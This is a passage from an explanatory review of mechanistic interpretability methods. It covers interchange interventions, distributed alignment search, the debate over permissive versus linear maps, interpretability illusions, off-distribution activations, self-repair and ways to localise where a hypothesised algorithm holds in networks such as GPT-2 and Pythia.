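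Sutter and colleagues used interchange intervention training to make some networks implement the And-Or-And algorithm and others implement And-Or. With linear maps, the intended algorithm scored about 100 per cent in the second layer, where the training had placed the variables. The other algorithm scored about 75 per cent in the And-Or-And networks and 65 per cent in the And-Or networks. With RevNets as the maps, both algorithms scored at or near 100 per cent in both kinds of network.

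### Language models that can't do the task

The researchers then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on indirect objects. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named in the sentence. The algorithm then answers with the other person's name. Switching the variable's value should therefore switch the answer.

Of the four model sizes tested, only the two larger ones (160 million and 410 million parameters) learn this task. Yet with RevNets as the invertible maps, the researchers reached 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on all four sizes before training, when the weights were still random. The theorem doesn't cover these random models, because they don't solve the task. An invertible map doesn't change the network's output when nothing is swapped, so a random model with perfect IIA still fails the ordinary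 questions. Reporting the network's accuracy next to its IIA would reveal this failure, but it wouldn't detect a network that solves the task by a different algorithm.

Pythia's developers saved copies of each model during training, so the researchers could see how complex a map they needed at each stage. For the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer RevNet was nearly perfect throughout, and so was a four-layer one, apart from a dip at step 1,000. RevNets with one or two layers reached 100 per cent only later. The linear map's score came close to 100 per cent only at the end of training. It roughly followed the model's own accuracy, which began to rise around step 3,000.

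Training therefore makes the algorithm easier to find in the model, even though it hardly changes the highest score. This suggests reporting how complex a map has to be, along with how well it scores, but nobody has a principled way to weigh one against the other. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same argument about probes, because a powerful enough probe can learn the task itself, and never settled it.

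Changing the names had a much clearer effect. In the main experiment, the training and test sentences differed but could share names. When the researchers used separate sets of names, they could no longer find a working map for the random 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the RevNet was still perfect and the linear map did reasonably well. It seems the maps for the random model had learned something about particular names, whereas the trained model represents the pattern in a way that carries over to new ones.

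### An old problem about computation

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) connects the theorem to similar results that have worried philosophers for decades. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam suggested that a physical system carries out a computation if we can map its states onto the computation's states so that the transitions match. Putnam and John Searle later argued that this condition is far too weak, because with few limits on the mapping, almost anything would count as carrying out almost any computation.

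In "Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?" (1996), David Chalmers proposed a stricter condition for implementing a computation. The system must have separate parts that correspond to the parts of the computation and affect one another in the corresponding ways. Causal abstraction is a precise version of this idea. Geiger and colleagues therefore regard the new theorem as a stronger triviality argument than earlier ones, since it applies even when the mapping must preserve causal relations and the effects of hypothetical changes.

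They respond by defining implementation relative to a class of allowed maps, such as all linear maps or all invertible ones. On this view, "the network implements And-Or" is incomplete until the researcher specifies the class.

They are also willing to accept the most permissive version as a minimal definition. If we only want to control the network, an unrestricted map is excellent. We can use it to find exactly which activation to insert to get the output the algorithm predicts, and to change one variable while leaving the others alone. But they argue that the permissive definition doesn't guarantee a good explanation.

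One of their examples is a circuit for the hierarchical equality task. The natural circuit compares the two objects in each pair and then compares the two results. In an alternative circuit, one part compares the first two objects, another computes the final answer directly from all four, and the output just copies that answer.

We can translate the alternative into the natural circuit, because the first comparison and the final answer together determine the second comparison. But some simple changes to the natural circuit then correspond to strange changes to the alternative. To set the first comparison to "same", we have to fix one part of the alternative and rewrite the rule for the other so that it depends only on the second pair. Most people would probably deny that the alternative works by comparing two comparisons, even though the translation is exact.

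### Prediction as the reason to restrict maps

Geiger and colleagues think this reluctance comes from what we expect an explanation to do. Researchers almost always want to know what a network will do on a task that nobody has fully defined, when it gets new inputs or further training, and not just to explain the inputs they have already tested.

Suppose a child is shown a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and can say whether the pairs are alike in that both match or neither does. If the child does this by comparing the results of two comparisons, we would expect the same ability with arrows, as long as the child can tell up from down. This prediction depends on arrows entering the same process in the same way as faces. A variable that the system itself uses might give us reason to expect that, but a map that someone built around the original inputs does not.

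The experiment with new names supports this argument because it distinguished the trained model from the random one, which IIA on familiar names could not do. The earlier work on Alpaca also supports it, since only the trained model's alignment also worked on new price ranges. Geiger and colleagues also cite Huang and others, who found that variables located with linear maps help predict whether a model will answer correctly on altered versions of a task, such as a price comparison in Turkish lira.

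But generalization can't always distinguish between algorithms. The RevNets that matched the network to both And-Or and And-Or-And also worked on new random inputs. That experiment had no equivalent of the new names, so a larger change in the inputs might have distinguished the two algorithms. Even then, both give the same answer on every input, so choosing between them would help with prediction only if the network started to make mistakes or developers trained it further.

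Geiger and colleagues seem to overstate how hard it is to find the maps the theorem requires. They write that Sutter's group found it strikingly difficult to identify these maps, and that even multi-layered reversible networks couldn't learn them. This is true of the algorithm that stores the first object, but for the other algorithms, training usually found a map that worked.

### What a variable represents

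The choice of maps also affects what we can say a network represents. Geiger and colleagues count part of a network as representing a property if the part carries information about the property, the network uses that information for the task, and the part can sometimes get the property wrong.

In the adder above, the coordinate u carries information about x + y, and swapping it changes the output as if the network used that sum. If playing the right causal role were enough for representation, u would represent x + y and, by the same reasoning, y + z. Loose maps therefore allow too many representations as well as too many algorithms.

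Some philosophers would solve this by first deciding, on independent grounds, what a system represents, and then allowing only maps that respect those representations. Geiger and colleagues consider this proposal. Their account of causal explanation is about predicting what happens under interventions, and they observe that the proposal has to appeal to something beyond that.

The condition about getting things wrong causes a further difficulty. Suppose a network treats one mismatched pair as a match and so gives the wrong answer. A slightly different algorithm with that mistake built in would fit the network perfectly, and according to that algorithm the network has made no error. To say that the network misrepresents the pair, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm without the mistake, even though it fits less well. Geiger and colleagues suggest that simpler algorithms may be better guides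 to new behaviour.

### Is there anything special about linear maps?

One practical reason to prefer linear maps is that much of a network's computation consists of multiplying activations by matrices, so later layers can easily use information stored linearly. Researchers have also used linear maps to locate variables in many language tasks, from arithmetic to grammar. Geiger and colleagues know of no variable in a pretrained large language model that researchers have shown to be stored non-linearly.

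Language models place months and weekdays on circles, which need two dimensions instead of one, but a rotation can still isolate the plane that contains each circle.

Some smaller networks are exceptions. Some recurrent networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols stored each symbol as a vector, with its direction representing the symbol and its length representing the position in the sequence, and added these vectors together. No linear map can separate the positions, because the vectors for the same symbol at two positions lie along the same line. A tester who allowed only linear maps would wrongly conclude that the network had no variable for the symbol at each position.

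A representation that seems non-linear sometimes has a linear description. Researchers first reported that a model trained on the board game Othello represented the board non-linearly, but others later found a linear representation of it.

The dilemma in the title of the paper by Sutter and colleagues is that a linear test can miss variables that the network has, while an unrestricted test can find variables that aren't there. They lean towards linear maps for Pythia because the linear score rose with the model's ability, but say that they can't justify this formally. The linear score was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may have learned part of the task.

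Geiger and colleagues also treat linearity as a rough guide to which variables a system can use, not as a principled limit. They expect the right restrictions to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks. Neuroscientists have a similar disagreement, with some calling linear maps too permissive and others too restrictive.

For now, the most reasonable policy is probably to start with a linear map and treat anything more flexible as needing extra evidence.

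### Many explanations even under strict maps

Restricting the maps doesn't guarantee a single answer. Méloux and colleagues paired each variable with whole neurons and interpreted ranges of activation as 0 or 1, which is stricter in one respect than allowing rotations. They searched their small XOR network for working circuits, and they also started from algorithms and looked for places where the network might implement them.

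There are 56 ways to build XOR from AND, OR and NOT within the depth the study allowed, and its main example tested only two of them. Both had perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), and together they could be mapped onto the network in 159 ways, not counting mappings that were narrower versions of another. The search that started with circuits found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 valid interpretations each and 45,543 in total.

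They repeated the experiment on many networks with two hidden layers of between two and five neurons:

| Search | Median with 2 neurons per layer | Median with 5 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Find circuits, then interpret them | 38 | 910,000 |
| Choose algorithms, then locate them | 8 | 3,700 |

*Number of valid explanations per network, leaving out networks with none.*

Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one valid placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Selecting for simplicity didn't narrow the explanations to one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

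These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from a little added noise, so there are only 16 ordered pairs of inputs to swap between. A richer task would give false explanations more chances to fail.

The one experiment on a larger network used a classifier that tells handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, so the whole network has at least that many if the earlier layers contain any valid circuit. But the experiment counted only circuits, so it doesn't show how many algorithms would pass a swap test.

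Méloux and colleagues don't require explanations to be unique. Physicists describe the same motion with either Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities but make identical predictions. If a researcher only wants to predict or control a network, several explanations may work equally well. Uniqueness matters more if the goal is to identify the steps the network takes.

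### Which changes of coordinates are harmless

Some alignments differ only in description. For example, if a coordinate holds S, its cube does too, and swapping either has the same effect. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) work out which changes of coordinates always leave the effect of a swap the same. They consider methods that recover a group of coordinates, or block, for each concept but leave the coordinates inside the block undetermined.

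Suppose an algorithm fits a network, with one block of coordinates for each variable. Zaghw and colleagues prove that every algorithm that fits these blocks will still fit if we apply any invertible function, linear or not, within a block and rearrange the coordinates, as long as we keep track of which coordinates belong to which variable. Any other change will break the fit for at least one possible algorithm.

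They illustrate the second half of the theorem with two bits, each in its own block. If we replace the first bit with a new coordinate that is 1 when the two bits differ, and keep the second bit, we lose no information. But to set the original first bit to 0, we now have to copy the second coordinate into the first, so the value we insert depends on the current state, and neither original bit has its own block any more.

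A change that mixes blocks can still be harmless for a particular algorithm. Suppose the algorithm uses only whether two bits in the same block differ. Flipping both bits whenever some bit in another block is 1 doesn't change whether they differ.

This result suggests that a non-linear function is safe, however complicated, if it stays within a variable's block. Even a simple function can cause problems if it mixes blocks. The triviality construction mixes all of them, since each new coordinate depends on the whole activation. But the theorem only covers changes to an alignment that is already correct. It doesn't identify the right blocks to start with, and a rotation that finds them also has to mix neurons.

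### When two networks use the same algorithm

Researchers may be able to compare two networks without naming an algorithm for either. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The paper uses the word "interpretation" because the description of a network's algorithm depends on how much detail the researcher wants to include.

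Nobody can check every possible network, so the method estimates equivalence with a score called congruity. It first makes variants of each network by changing parts that don't seem to matter for the task, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. It then measures whether each network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. The score is 0 if the network's own variant is always closer, and 1 if it is closer only half the time, because similarity then doesn't distinguish the two networks.

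The researchers checked the method on transformers that decide whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand, four based on sorting the list and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each. Networks with the same solution had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflected broader similarities between solutions.

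The method gave plausible results for language models too. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for indirect objects and Pythia models use another. Average congruity was 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. If the result holds up, researchers could study a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one. But some pairs from different families scored unexpectedly high, and Sun and Toneva aren't sure why.

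Congruity scores are hard to compare across tasks. GPT-2's next-token prediction and its part-of-speech labelling had a congruity of 0.48, which is higher than the average between two ways of sorting a list. The method also needs a reliable circuit, since changing a part that matters could change the algorithm. And it measures similarity by how well a linear function can turn one network's activations into the other's, so researchers still have to decide which maps to allow.

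## Swaps that put the network in states it never reaches by itself

Every swap builds an internal state from at least two inputs. Sometimes a single input would produce the same state. In the adder that stores S = x + y and passes along z, swapping S from (4, 5, 7) into a run on (1, 2, 3) leaves the two sites holding 9 and 3. The input (4, 5, 3) produces the same values, so the swap shows how the network behaves in a state it can reach by itself.

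This works because S and z can take any combination of values and the two sites hold nothing else. Trained networks often meet neither condition. Erik describes the resulting problem in two steps. First, the tester combines activations that are each normal but come from different inputs, and there may be no single input that produces that combination. Then a later part of the network uses the combination to compute its own activation, which may also be one that no input produces. Researchers call such activations off-distribution.

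The parenthesis checker is an extreme case, since its most detailed hypothesis combines up to 51 inputs in one run. A string with five open parentheses among its last ten must have either five or six among its last eleven. After scrubbing, the depth head may receive one activation from a string with five among the last ten and the next from a string with one among the last eleven. Both strings pass the depth check, so the hypothesis permits the mixture, but no real string has both counts. Redwood Research ruled out some of the strangest mixtures, such as those with several end-of-string markers. The scores don't separate the remaining loss caused by odd mixtures from the loss caused by mistakes in the hypothesis.

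*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that swapping coordinates nearly always produces some states that the network never reaches by itself. Suppose a network's activations fill a disc of radius 1 centered at the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. Swaps are certain to stay within a set only if it already contains every combination of its coordinates' values, as a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes does.

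### How the verdict can come out wrong

A hypothesis can fail a swap test even though it correctly describes every ordinary run. Suppose a network reports whether a digit is at least 5. Parts P and Q both output the digit. A third part, R, outputs P − Q if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so it outputs 0 on every input. The final step computes P − 10R and answers "yes" if the result is at least 5.

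The hypothesis is that P matters only through whether the digit is at least 5, so the test may replace a 6 at P with a 9. If Q still holds 6, R outputs 3, the final step computes 9 − 30 = −21, and the answer changes to "no". P's exact value never affects the answer on an input that the network can receive. A strict reader could still say that the hypothesis should fail, because the exact value can affect the answer after such a swap.

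The opposite error is also possible. Grant and colleagues give the example of a layer that holds four numbers and makes a decision from the sign of

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

On every input h₁ equals h₂, so they cancel and the decision depends on the other two. Let the base activation be (1, 1, 1, 1), where y = 1, and the source activation be (3, 3, −1, −1), where y = −1. A tester who wrongly thinks h₂ holds the decision copies its source value into the base and gets (1, 3, 1, 1). This gives y = −1, so the decision flips as predicted and the false hypothesis passes. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practice, but a learned alignment can exploit a similar effect.

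A step-by-step check limits these problems because the tester never passes the mixed state on to later parts, which also stops small errors from growing. Erik imagines a network that simulates a double pendulum with 64-bit numbers, and a hypothesis that describes the same simulation with 32-bit numbers. Each step is almost exactly right, but a double pendulum is chaotic, so after enough steps the two give completely different outputs. A test that compares only final outputs would reject the hypothesis.

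### A direction that works although the network ignores it

DAS can find directions that make swaps succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. They illustrate it with a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

- h₁ = x, but the output ignores it. They call this unit disconnected.
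- h₂ = 0 on every input, although changing it would change the output. They call this unit dormant.
- h₃ = x, and the output uses it.

The output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. To swap along a direction v of length 1, the tester computes

h_new = h_base + [(h_source − h_base) · v] v

A base input of 1 gives the hidden activations (1, 0, 1), and a source input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Let v be the unit vector (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which points equally along h₁ and h₂. The two activations differ by 4/√2 along v, so the swap adds (2, 2, 0) to the base activation.

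| What the tester swaps | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mixture of h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Swapping h₁ or h₂ alone has no effect on the output, but swapping along their mixture works perfectly. The disconnected unit, h₁, differs between the two inputs, and swapping along the mixture adds half of that difference to the dormant unit, h₂, which affects the output. This sets h₂ to 2, a value it never has on an ordinary input.

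MLP layers have plenty of room for such mixtures. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 hidden neurons, and a matrix turns their activations into the 768 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation therefore have no effect on anything later.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the indirect-object task, where some heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name movers in later layers use that signal. The MLP in layer 8 sits between these two groups of heads, but the researchers who mapped the circuit had found no significant role for it. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for the order of the names in that MLP, and another in the residual stream just after it. They tested both directions on sentences with new names and templates.

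| What they swapped | Logit difference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, minus the part that later layers ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, minus the part that the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

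*Above 100 per cent in the first column, the network prefers the wrong name on average.*

The two sentences in each pair differed only in the order of the names. Swapping the MLP's whole activation made the network slightly more confident in the right name. If the MLP carried the order of the names, this swap should have worked at least as well as swapping one direction. The MLP's output also hardly distinguished the two orders before the swap along the learned direction, but distinguished them strongly afterwards. The residual-stream direction passed the same checks easily.

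Makelov and colleagues expect to find such directions in most MLP layers that lie between two communicating parts. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they still found a direction, and its effect was even stronger than the original's. Finding such a direction is therefore little evidence about what the MLP has learned.

They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Swapping activations along one direction in an MLP could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect vanished when they removed the part of that direction that later layers ignore. This may also explain why a popular method of editing facts by slightly changing one layer's weights works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. In layers 20 to 35, the edit was nearly equivalent to an intervention on one direction, and that intervention also relied on the ignored part.

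### The reply from the developers of DAS

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) accepts that these directions are common but rejects the word "illusion". Activations naturally vary in some directions that have no effect on later layers. So a variable that the network really does spread over many neurons may also have a part with no effect, and finding such a part shouldn't discredit the direction.

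They argue that removing the ignored part would discredit even h₃ in the toy network. Removing it from (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along this shorter vector raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. But Makelov and colleagues define the swap for directions of length 1, and rescaling the vector to that length brings the output back to 5.

The rescaled test doesn't help Makelov and colleagues here either, because the mixture of h₁ and h₂ also gives 5. The toy network outputs one number, so only one direction in its hidden layer, (0, 2, 1), can affect the output, and both candidates reduce to it. The check is more meaningful in GPT-2, where the MLP outputs 768 numbers.

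The two groups also agree that if we rotate the toy network's hidden layer so that the mixture becomes a coordinate, the output is x − x + x. The mixture supplies the first x, a second coordinate cancels it, and h₃ supplies the last x. On this description the mixture does carry x, and swapping its value breaks the cancellation. Makelov and colleagues admit that GPT-2's MLP might also contain two signals about name order that cancel each other.

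They consider this unlikely, because strong signals would have to cancel almost exactly in layer after layer. They also acknowledge that nobody has a definition of the "true" explanation that would settle the matter, and that their view treats heads and MLP layers as natural units. If a researcher may mix coordinates from different components, it is much harder to call the direction illusory.

Wu and colleagues also reply that an IIA of 4.2 per cent is a failure to find anything, given that GPT-2 answers over 90 per cent of the original questions correctly. When they ran DAS themselves, they got an IIA of about 4 per cent in the MLP and 70 per cent in the residual stream after the same layer. They add that the logit measure can show a large effect when nothing important has changed. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer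 stays the same.

Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to the same task. GPT-2 normally gives the right name about 33 times the probability of the wrong one. Removing 46.7 per cent of the logit difference reduces that ratio to roughly 6 to 1, and three components that each had this effect would together change the answer.

The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to make the model repeat the source input's answer, and it would probably fail on other facts.

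So neither experiment shows the illusion producing a high IIA on new examples, which is the result a careful user of DAS would rely on. Even so, the swap in the MLP created a signal that was almost absent before. The remaining dispute is whether a direction that matters only after a swap is part of the network's mechanism. Makelov and colleagues seem to have the better case on how GPT-2 normally chooses a name.

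### How far swapped activations stray

Grant and colleagues measured how much interventions change the distribution of activations. They collected activations from ordinary runs and from runs with an intervention, then computed the Earth Mover's Distance between the two sets. This is the smallest average distance the points in one set would have to move to match the other. For comparison, they measured the same distance between two sets of ordinary activations.

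Grant and colleagues tested three methods: adding the average difference between two conditions to an activation, rebuilding an activation with a sparse autoencoder, and Boundless DAS on the price-range task from the Alpaca study. All three moved activations further than the ordinary comparison did. They stress that this doesn't make the earlier conclusions wrong, because some divergence is harmless.

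Divergence from the network's normal states doesn't undermine a claim about its output if nothing downstream depends on the difference. For example, if later layers use only the sign of a number, replacing 1 with 3 doesn't change the output, even if 3 never normally appears alongside the other activations. The same replacement could still mislead a researcher whose claim is about a layer between the swap and the output.

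The harmful kinds involve parts of the network that are normally inactive. In one of their examples, a network assigns an input to class A if any of three units is active. Inputs from class A activate the first or second unit but never the third, and inputs from class B activate none. Adding the average difference between the classes to one of the B activations changes the answer to A, but only by activating the third unit. The researcher sees the expected answer and has no sign that it depended on a unit that neither class normally activates.

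A change can also look harmless in one context and produce abnormal behavior in another. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a context value and a third class, C. The altered activation still gives A when the context value is below 0.75, but it gives C between 0.75 and 1, where no ordinary input does. Testing every possible context is impractical, so a tester can't rule out such effects completely.

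To keep swapped activations closer to normal ones, they add a second term to the training of DAS, called the counterfactual latent (CL) loss. For each swap, they find ordinary inputs whose variables have the values that the swap should produce, and average their activations to get a target, h_CL. In the adder, a swap that should give S = 9 and z = 3 could use (4, 5, 3) and (2, 7, 3). Training then minimises

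total loss = DAS loss + ε × CL loss

CL loss = ½‖h_new − h_CL‖² − ½cos(h_new, h_CL)

The first part of the CL loss penalises distance from the target, the second rewards pointing in the same direction as the target, and ε sets the weight of the CL loss. On the price-range task, small values of ε reduced the divergence without lowering IIA, and may have raised IIA slightly.

Another version of the loss considers only the coordinates assigned to variables, and was tested on artificial activations with ten classes. Training with this loss alone reduced the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA was 99.9 per cent, compared with 99.7 for ordinary DAS. It also did better than ordinary DAS when the alignment was trained on one group of classes and tested on another. Across 30 alignments, divergence during training accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in IIA on the new classes.

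This is encouraging, but only the artificial experiment tested whether less divergence makes an alignment more reliable. A silent part can still become active even when the distance is smaller. The method also needs an ordinary input with the right combination of values. Few examples in the price-range dataset had a matching input, so the researchers generated one for each swap. If no input can have the required combination, the method has no target.

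### When other parts seem to compensate

A network may also hide an intervention's effect by compensating for it. Researchers have repeatedly found that when they ablate an important component, others contribute more and part of the behaviour survives, which is called self-repair. In GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, for example, "backup" heads seem to take over when the name movers are missing. If self-repair is real, a swap could fail at a site that holds the right variable because another component has compensated.

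Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of this apparent repair was happening before the intervention. Suppose one part adds 10 to the right answer's score, and a later part always subtracts 30 per cent of what the first part adds. The total is 10 − 3 = 7. If we remove the first part's signal, the later part's contribution rises from −3 to 0. This looks like repair, but the later part has followed the same rule throughout. Ahmad and colleagues call such a part a counterweight.

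They tested this on four language models that had to judge statements true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the asserted fact. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers set these neurons to a series of values, or doses, labelled λ. The ordinary value is λ = 1, the partner's value is λ = −1, and the midpoint is λ = 0. They then measured how much each later part supported the right answer, and fitted

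contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the part contributes at the midpoint, and γ is how strongly it responds to the dose. A counterweight has a negative γ. In the example above, own is 0 and γ is −3.

The contribution of a part that switches on only after damage should stay flat and then rise, whereas a counterweight's should change steadily. Of 81 later parts, 68 responded reliably to the dose, 52 as counterweights and 16 in the same direction as the main neurons. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a typical error of no more than 9 per cent of each part's range. In GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach showed the same pattern, all as counterweights.

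This is good evidence that some apparent self-repair isn't a reaction to damage, but it doesn't show that none of it is. Three of the ten heads in GPT-2 didn't fit the rule, the main experiments covered only one task, and the researchers chose parts whose weights had a recognisable link to words such as "true" and "false". The straight line also holds only between the ordinary value and the partner's value.

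The distinction changes what a failed swap means. If the later part is a counterweight, a hypothesis that omits it is incomplete, and adding it would correct the prediction. In the example, swapping in the opposite signal gives −10 + 3 = −7, while the hypothesis without the counterweight predicts −10. If a backup switches on only after the swap, the original hypothesis may be right about ordinary runs, and the failure reveals something about how the network handles damage.

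### What to check after a swap

When a swap fails, the tester can look for an ordinary input that should produce the same combination of values. For the adder, that input is (4, 5, 3). If the network gives the right answer on that input but not after the swap, the activations in the two runs must differ in something besides S and z. The alignment may have missed part of a variable, or the sites may carry other information that conflicts when it comes from two inputs. If the swapped activations closely match the ordinary ones and the answer is still wrong, mixing activations from two inputs can't explain the failure, and the failure is evidence against the hypothesis.

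When a hypothesis passes a test that swaps a learned direction, the tester can check the result by also swapping the whole site, using pairs of inputs that differ only in the variable under test. If the inputs differ in other ways, the comparison isn't fair, because swapping the whole site changes other variables too. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for the direction in the residual stream, where everything that earlier layers have written at a position passes through the same vector. This prevents earlier signals from bypassing the swap at that position, which they can do when the tester swaps a direction inside an MLP.

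The weight these unusual states deserve also depends on the purpose of the explanation. Erik argues that someone who plans to edit a network's activations has a strong reason to test what happens after such edits. It is much less clear that a hypothesis should have to pass such tests if someone only wants to predict how the network will behave on new inputs.

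## From an average score to a claim about the network

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask whether an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 70 per cent means that a hypothesis is mostly right or that it could be completely misleading. We can't tell from the score alone, because very different networks can produce it.

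### Two networks with almost the same score

Take a network that adds three numbers from 0 to 11. The hypothesis is that site L holds x + y and site M holds z, and the network outputs L + M. Here are two networks that don't quite fit:

- The switching network follows the hypothesis unless x is 0. When x is 0, L holds y + z and M holds x.
- The leaky network always stores x + y + 0.07z at L and 0.93z at M, then rounds the total to the nearest whole number.

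Both networks always give the right sum. In the switching network, every swap at L succeeds if x is above 0 in both inputs. If x is 0 in either input, the swap succeeds only by chance, one time in 12. It fails, for example, with a base input of (0, 4, 5) and a source input of (2, 3, 1). The algorithm predicts 2 + 3 + 5 = 10, but M holds 0 on this base input, so the network outputs 5. The IIA over all pairs is 85.4 per cent.

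In the leaky network, a swap brings in 7 per cent of the wrong z. Rounding removes this error unless the two values of z differ by at least 8, so the IIA is 86.1 per cent. A site with no role would score about 6 per cent, so both results look good.

For the switching network, we can keep the hypothesis for most inputs and add a rule for x = 0. But no rule about inputs will fix the hypothesis for the leaky network, because L holds exactly x + y only when z is 0.

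We can tell the networks apart by looking at which pairs fail. In the switching network, every failure involves one of the 144 inputs where x is 0, and no pair drawn from the other 1,584 fails. The leaky network also has large groups without failures, such as the inputs with z between 0 and 7, but the inputs with z between 4 and 11 would work just as well. If the boundary of a group could go in several places, the hypothesis is probably a little wrong everywhere.

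### Finding the inputs where a hypothesis holds

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, turn this kind of inspection into a procedure:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that ordinary mistakes don't count against the hypothesis.
2. Find a candidate alignment, for example with distributed alignment search (DAS).
3. Draw a graph that links two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions for every variable, and look for a large group in which nearly all pairs are linked.
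4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

In 2021, Geiger and colleagues searched for the largest subset of inputs without failures. Li and colleagues relax this search by requiring only 98 per cent of the pairs in a group to be linked. Their program starts from each of the ten inputs with the most links and adds whichever input keeps the group most densely linked.

They first tried this on a version of GPT-2 small that they had trained on a logic task. Each input contains three token comparisons, A, B and C, and the right answer is "(A and B) or C". They deliberately began with a hypothesis that had only one variable, the final answer. DAS found a site in the seventh layer where this hypothesis had an IIA of about 78 per cent.

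The graph split the inputs into two groups, one where "A and B" was false and one where it was true. When "A and B" is false, the answer is the same as C, which suggests that the site holds only C. If each comparison is true half the time, a site that holds only C should give an IIA of about 81 per cent, which is close to the measured score.

The researchers then added "A and B" as a variable and found a site where its IIA was nearly perfect. An earlier site scored lower for the same variable, and splitting the inputs again separated them by whether A was true. They concluded that the network computes "(A and B) or C" rather than "(A or C) and (B or C)", which gives the same output for every input. This is a good example of using failures to repair a hypothesis, although it helped that the researchers already knew the three comparisons and could label each input with them.

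Another experiment tested how Gemma-2-2B answers questions about a list of ten events. The model reads "John fills a cup with beer" and nine similar statements, then has to name the person who filled a cup. The hypothesis was that the model first works out the position of the relevant statement, then looks up the answer there. Only 24 per cent of pairs were linked. The hypothesis worked well for the first three positions and the last one, but not for those in the middle.

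The new method used only the swaps to find the same pattern that earlier researchers had found by checking each position by hand. The IIA was 90 per cent on new inputs selected by a classifier that used only the position, and 98 per cent on those selected by one that used features from a sparse autoencoder. Position is therefore probably not the only thing that determines whether the hypothesis works.

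The third experiment is less convincing. The researchers looked for a part of Llama-3.1-8B's activations that represented the language spoken in a city, but the IIA was only 14.3 per cent. Their method then found one group of English-speaking cities and another of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98 per cent. But swapping the language between two English-speaking cities shouldn't change the answer, so a site that plays no role in the answer would also score highly. The groups help explain why the alignment failed, but their high scores aren't evidence that the alignment worked for English and Spanish.

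Li and colleagues repaired a hypothesis only in the logic task, and most of their hypotheses had a single variable. They expect large groups to be harder to find when several variables interact.

### Combining several algorithms

Pîslar and colleagues instead respond to partial success by assigning different algorithms to different inputs. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and used DAS to look for each number, each sum of two numbers, and the total.

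They could find all three numbers separately up to the fourth layer, but only the total by layer 11. In between, several hypotheses were partly right, and the one using x + y did better than those using the other two partial sums, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to z when it processes y.

Under a combined algorithm, a layer might hold x + y for some inputs and only z for others. For any remaining inputs, the algorithm specifies only that the layer holds the total, x + y + z. This claim always passes the test but doesn't describe the steps used to compute the total. Pîslar and colleagues define a combined algorithm's strength as the share of inputs to which it assigns a more informative claim.

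Their program first sets a minimum IIA. For each candidate algorithm, it ranks the inputs by how many of their swaps succeed and adds them to a group while the average stays above the minimum. It keeps the algorithm with the largest group, removes those inputs and repeats the process.

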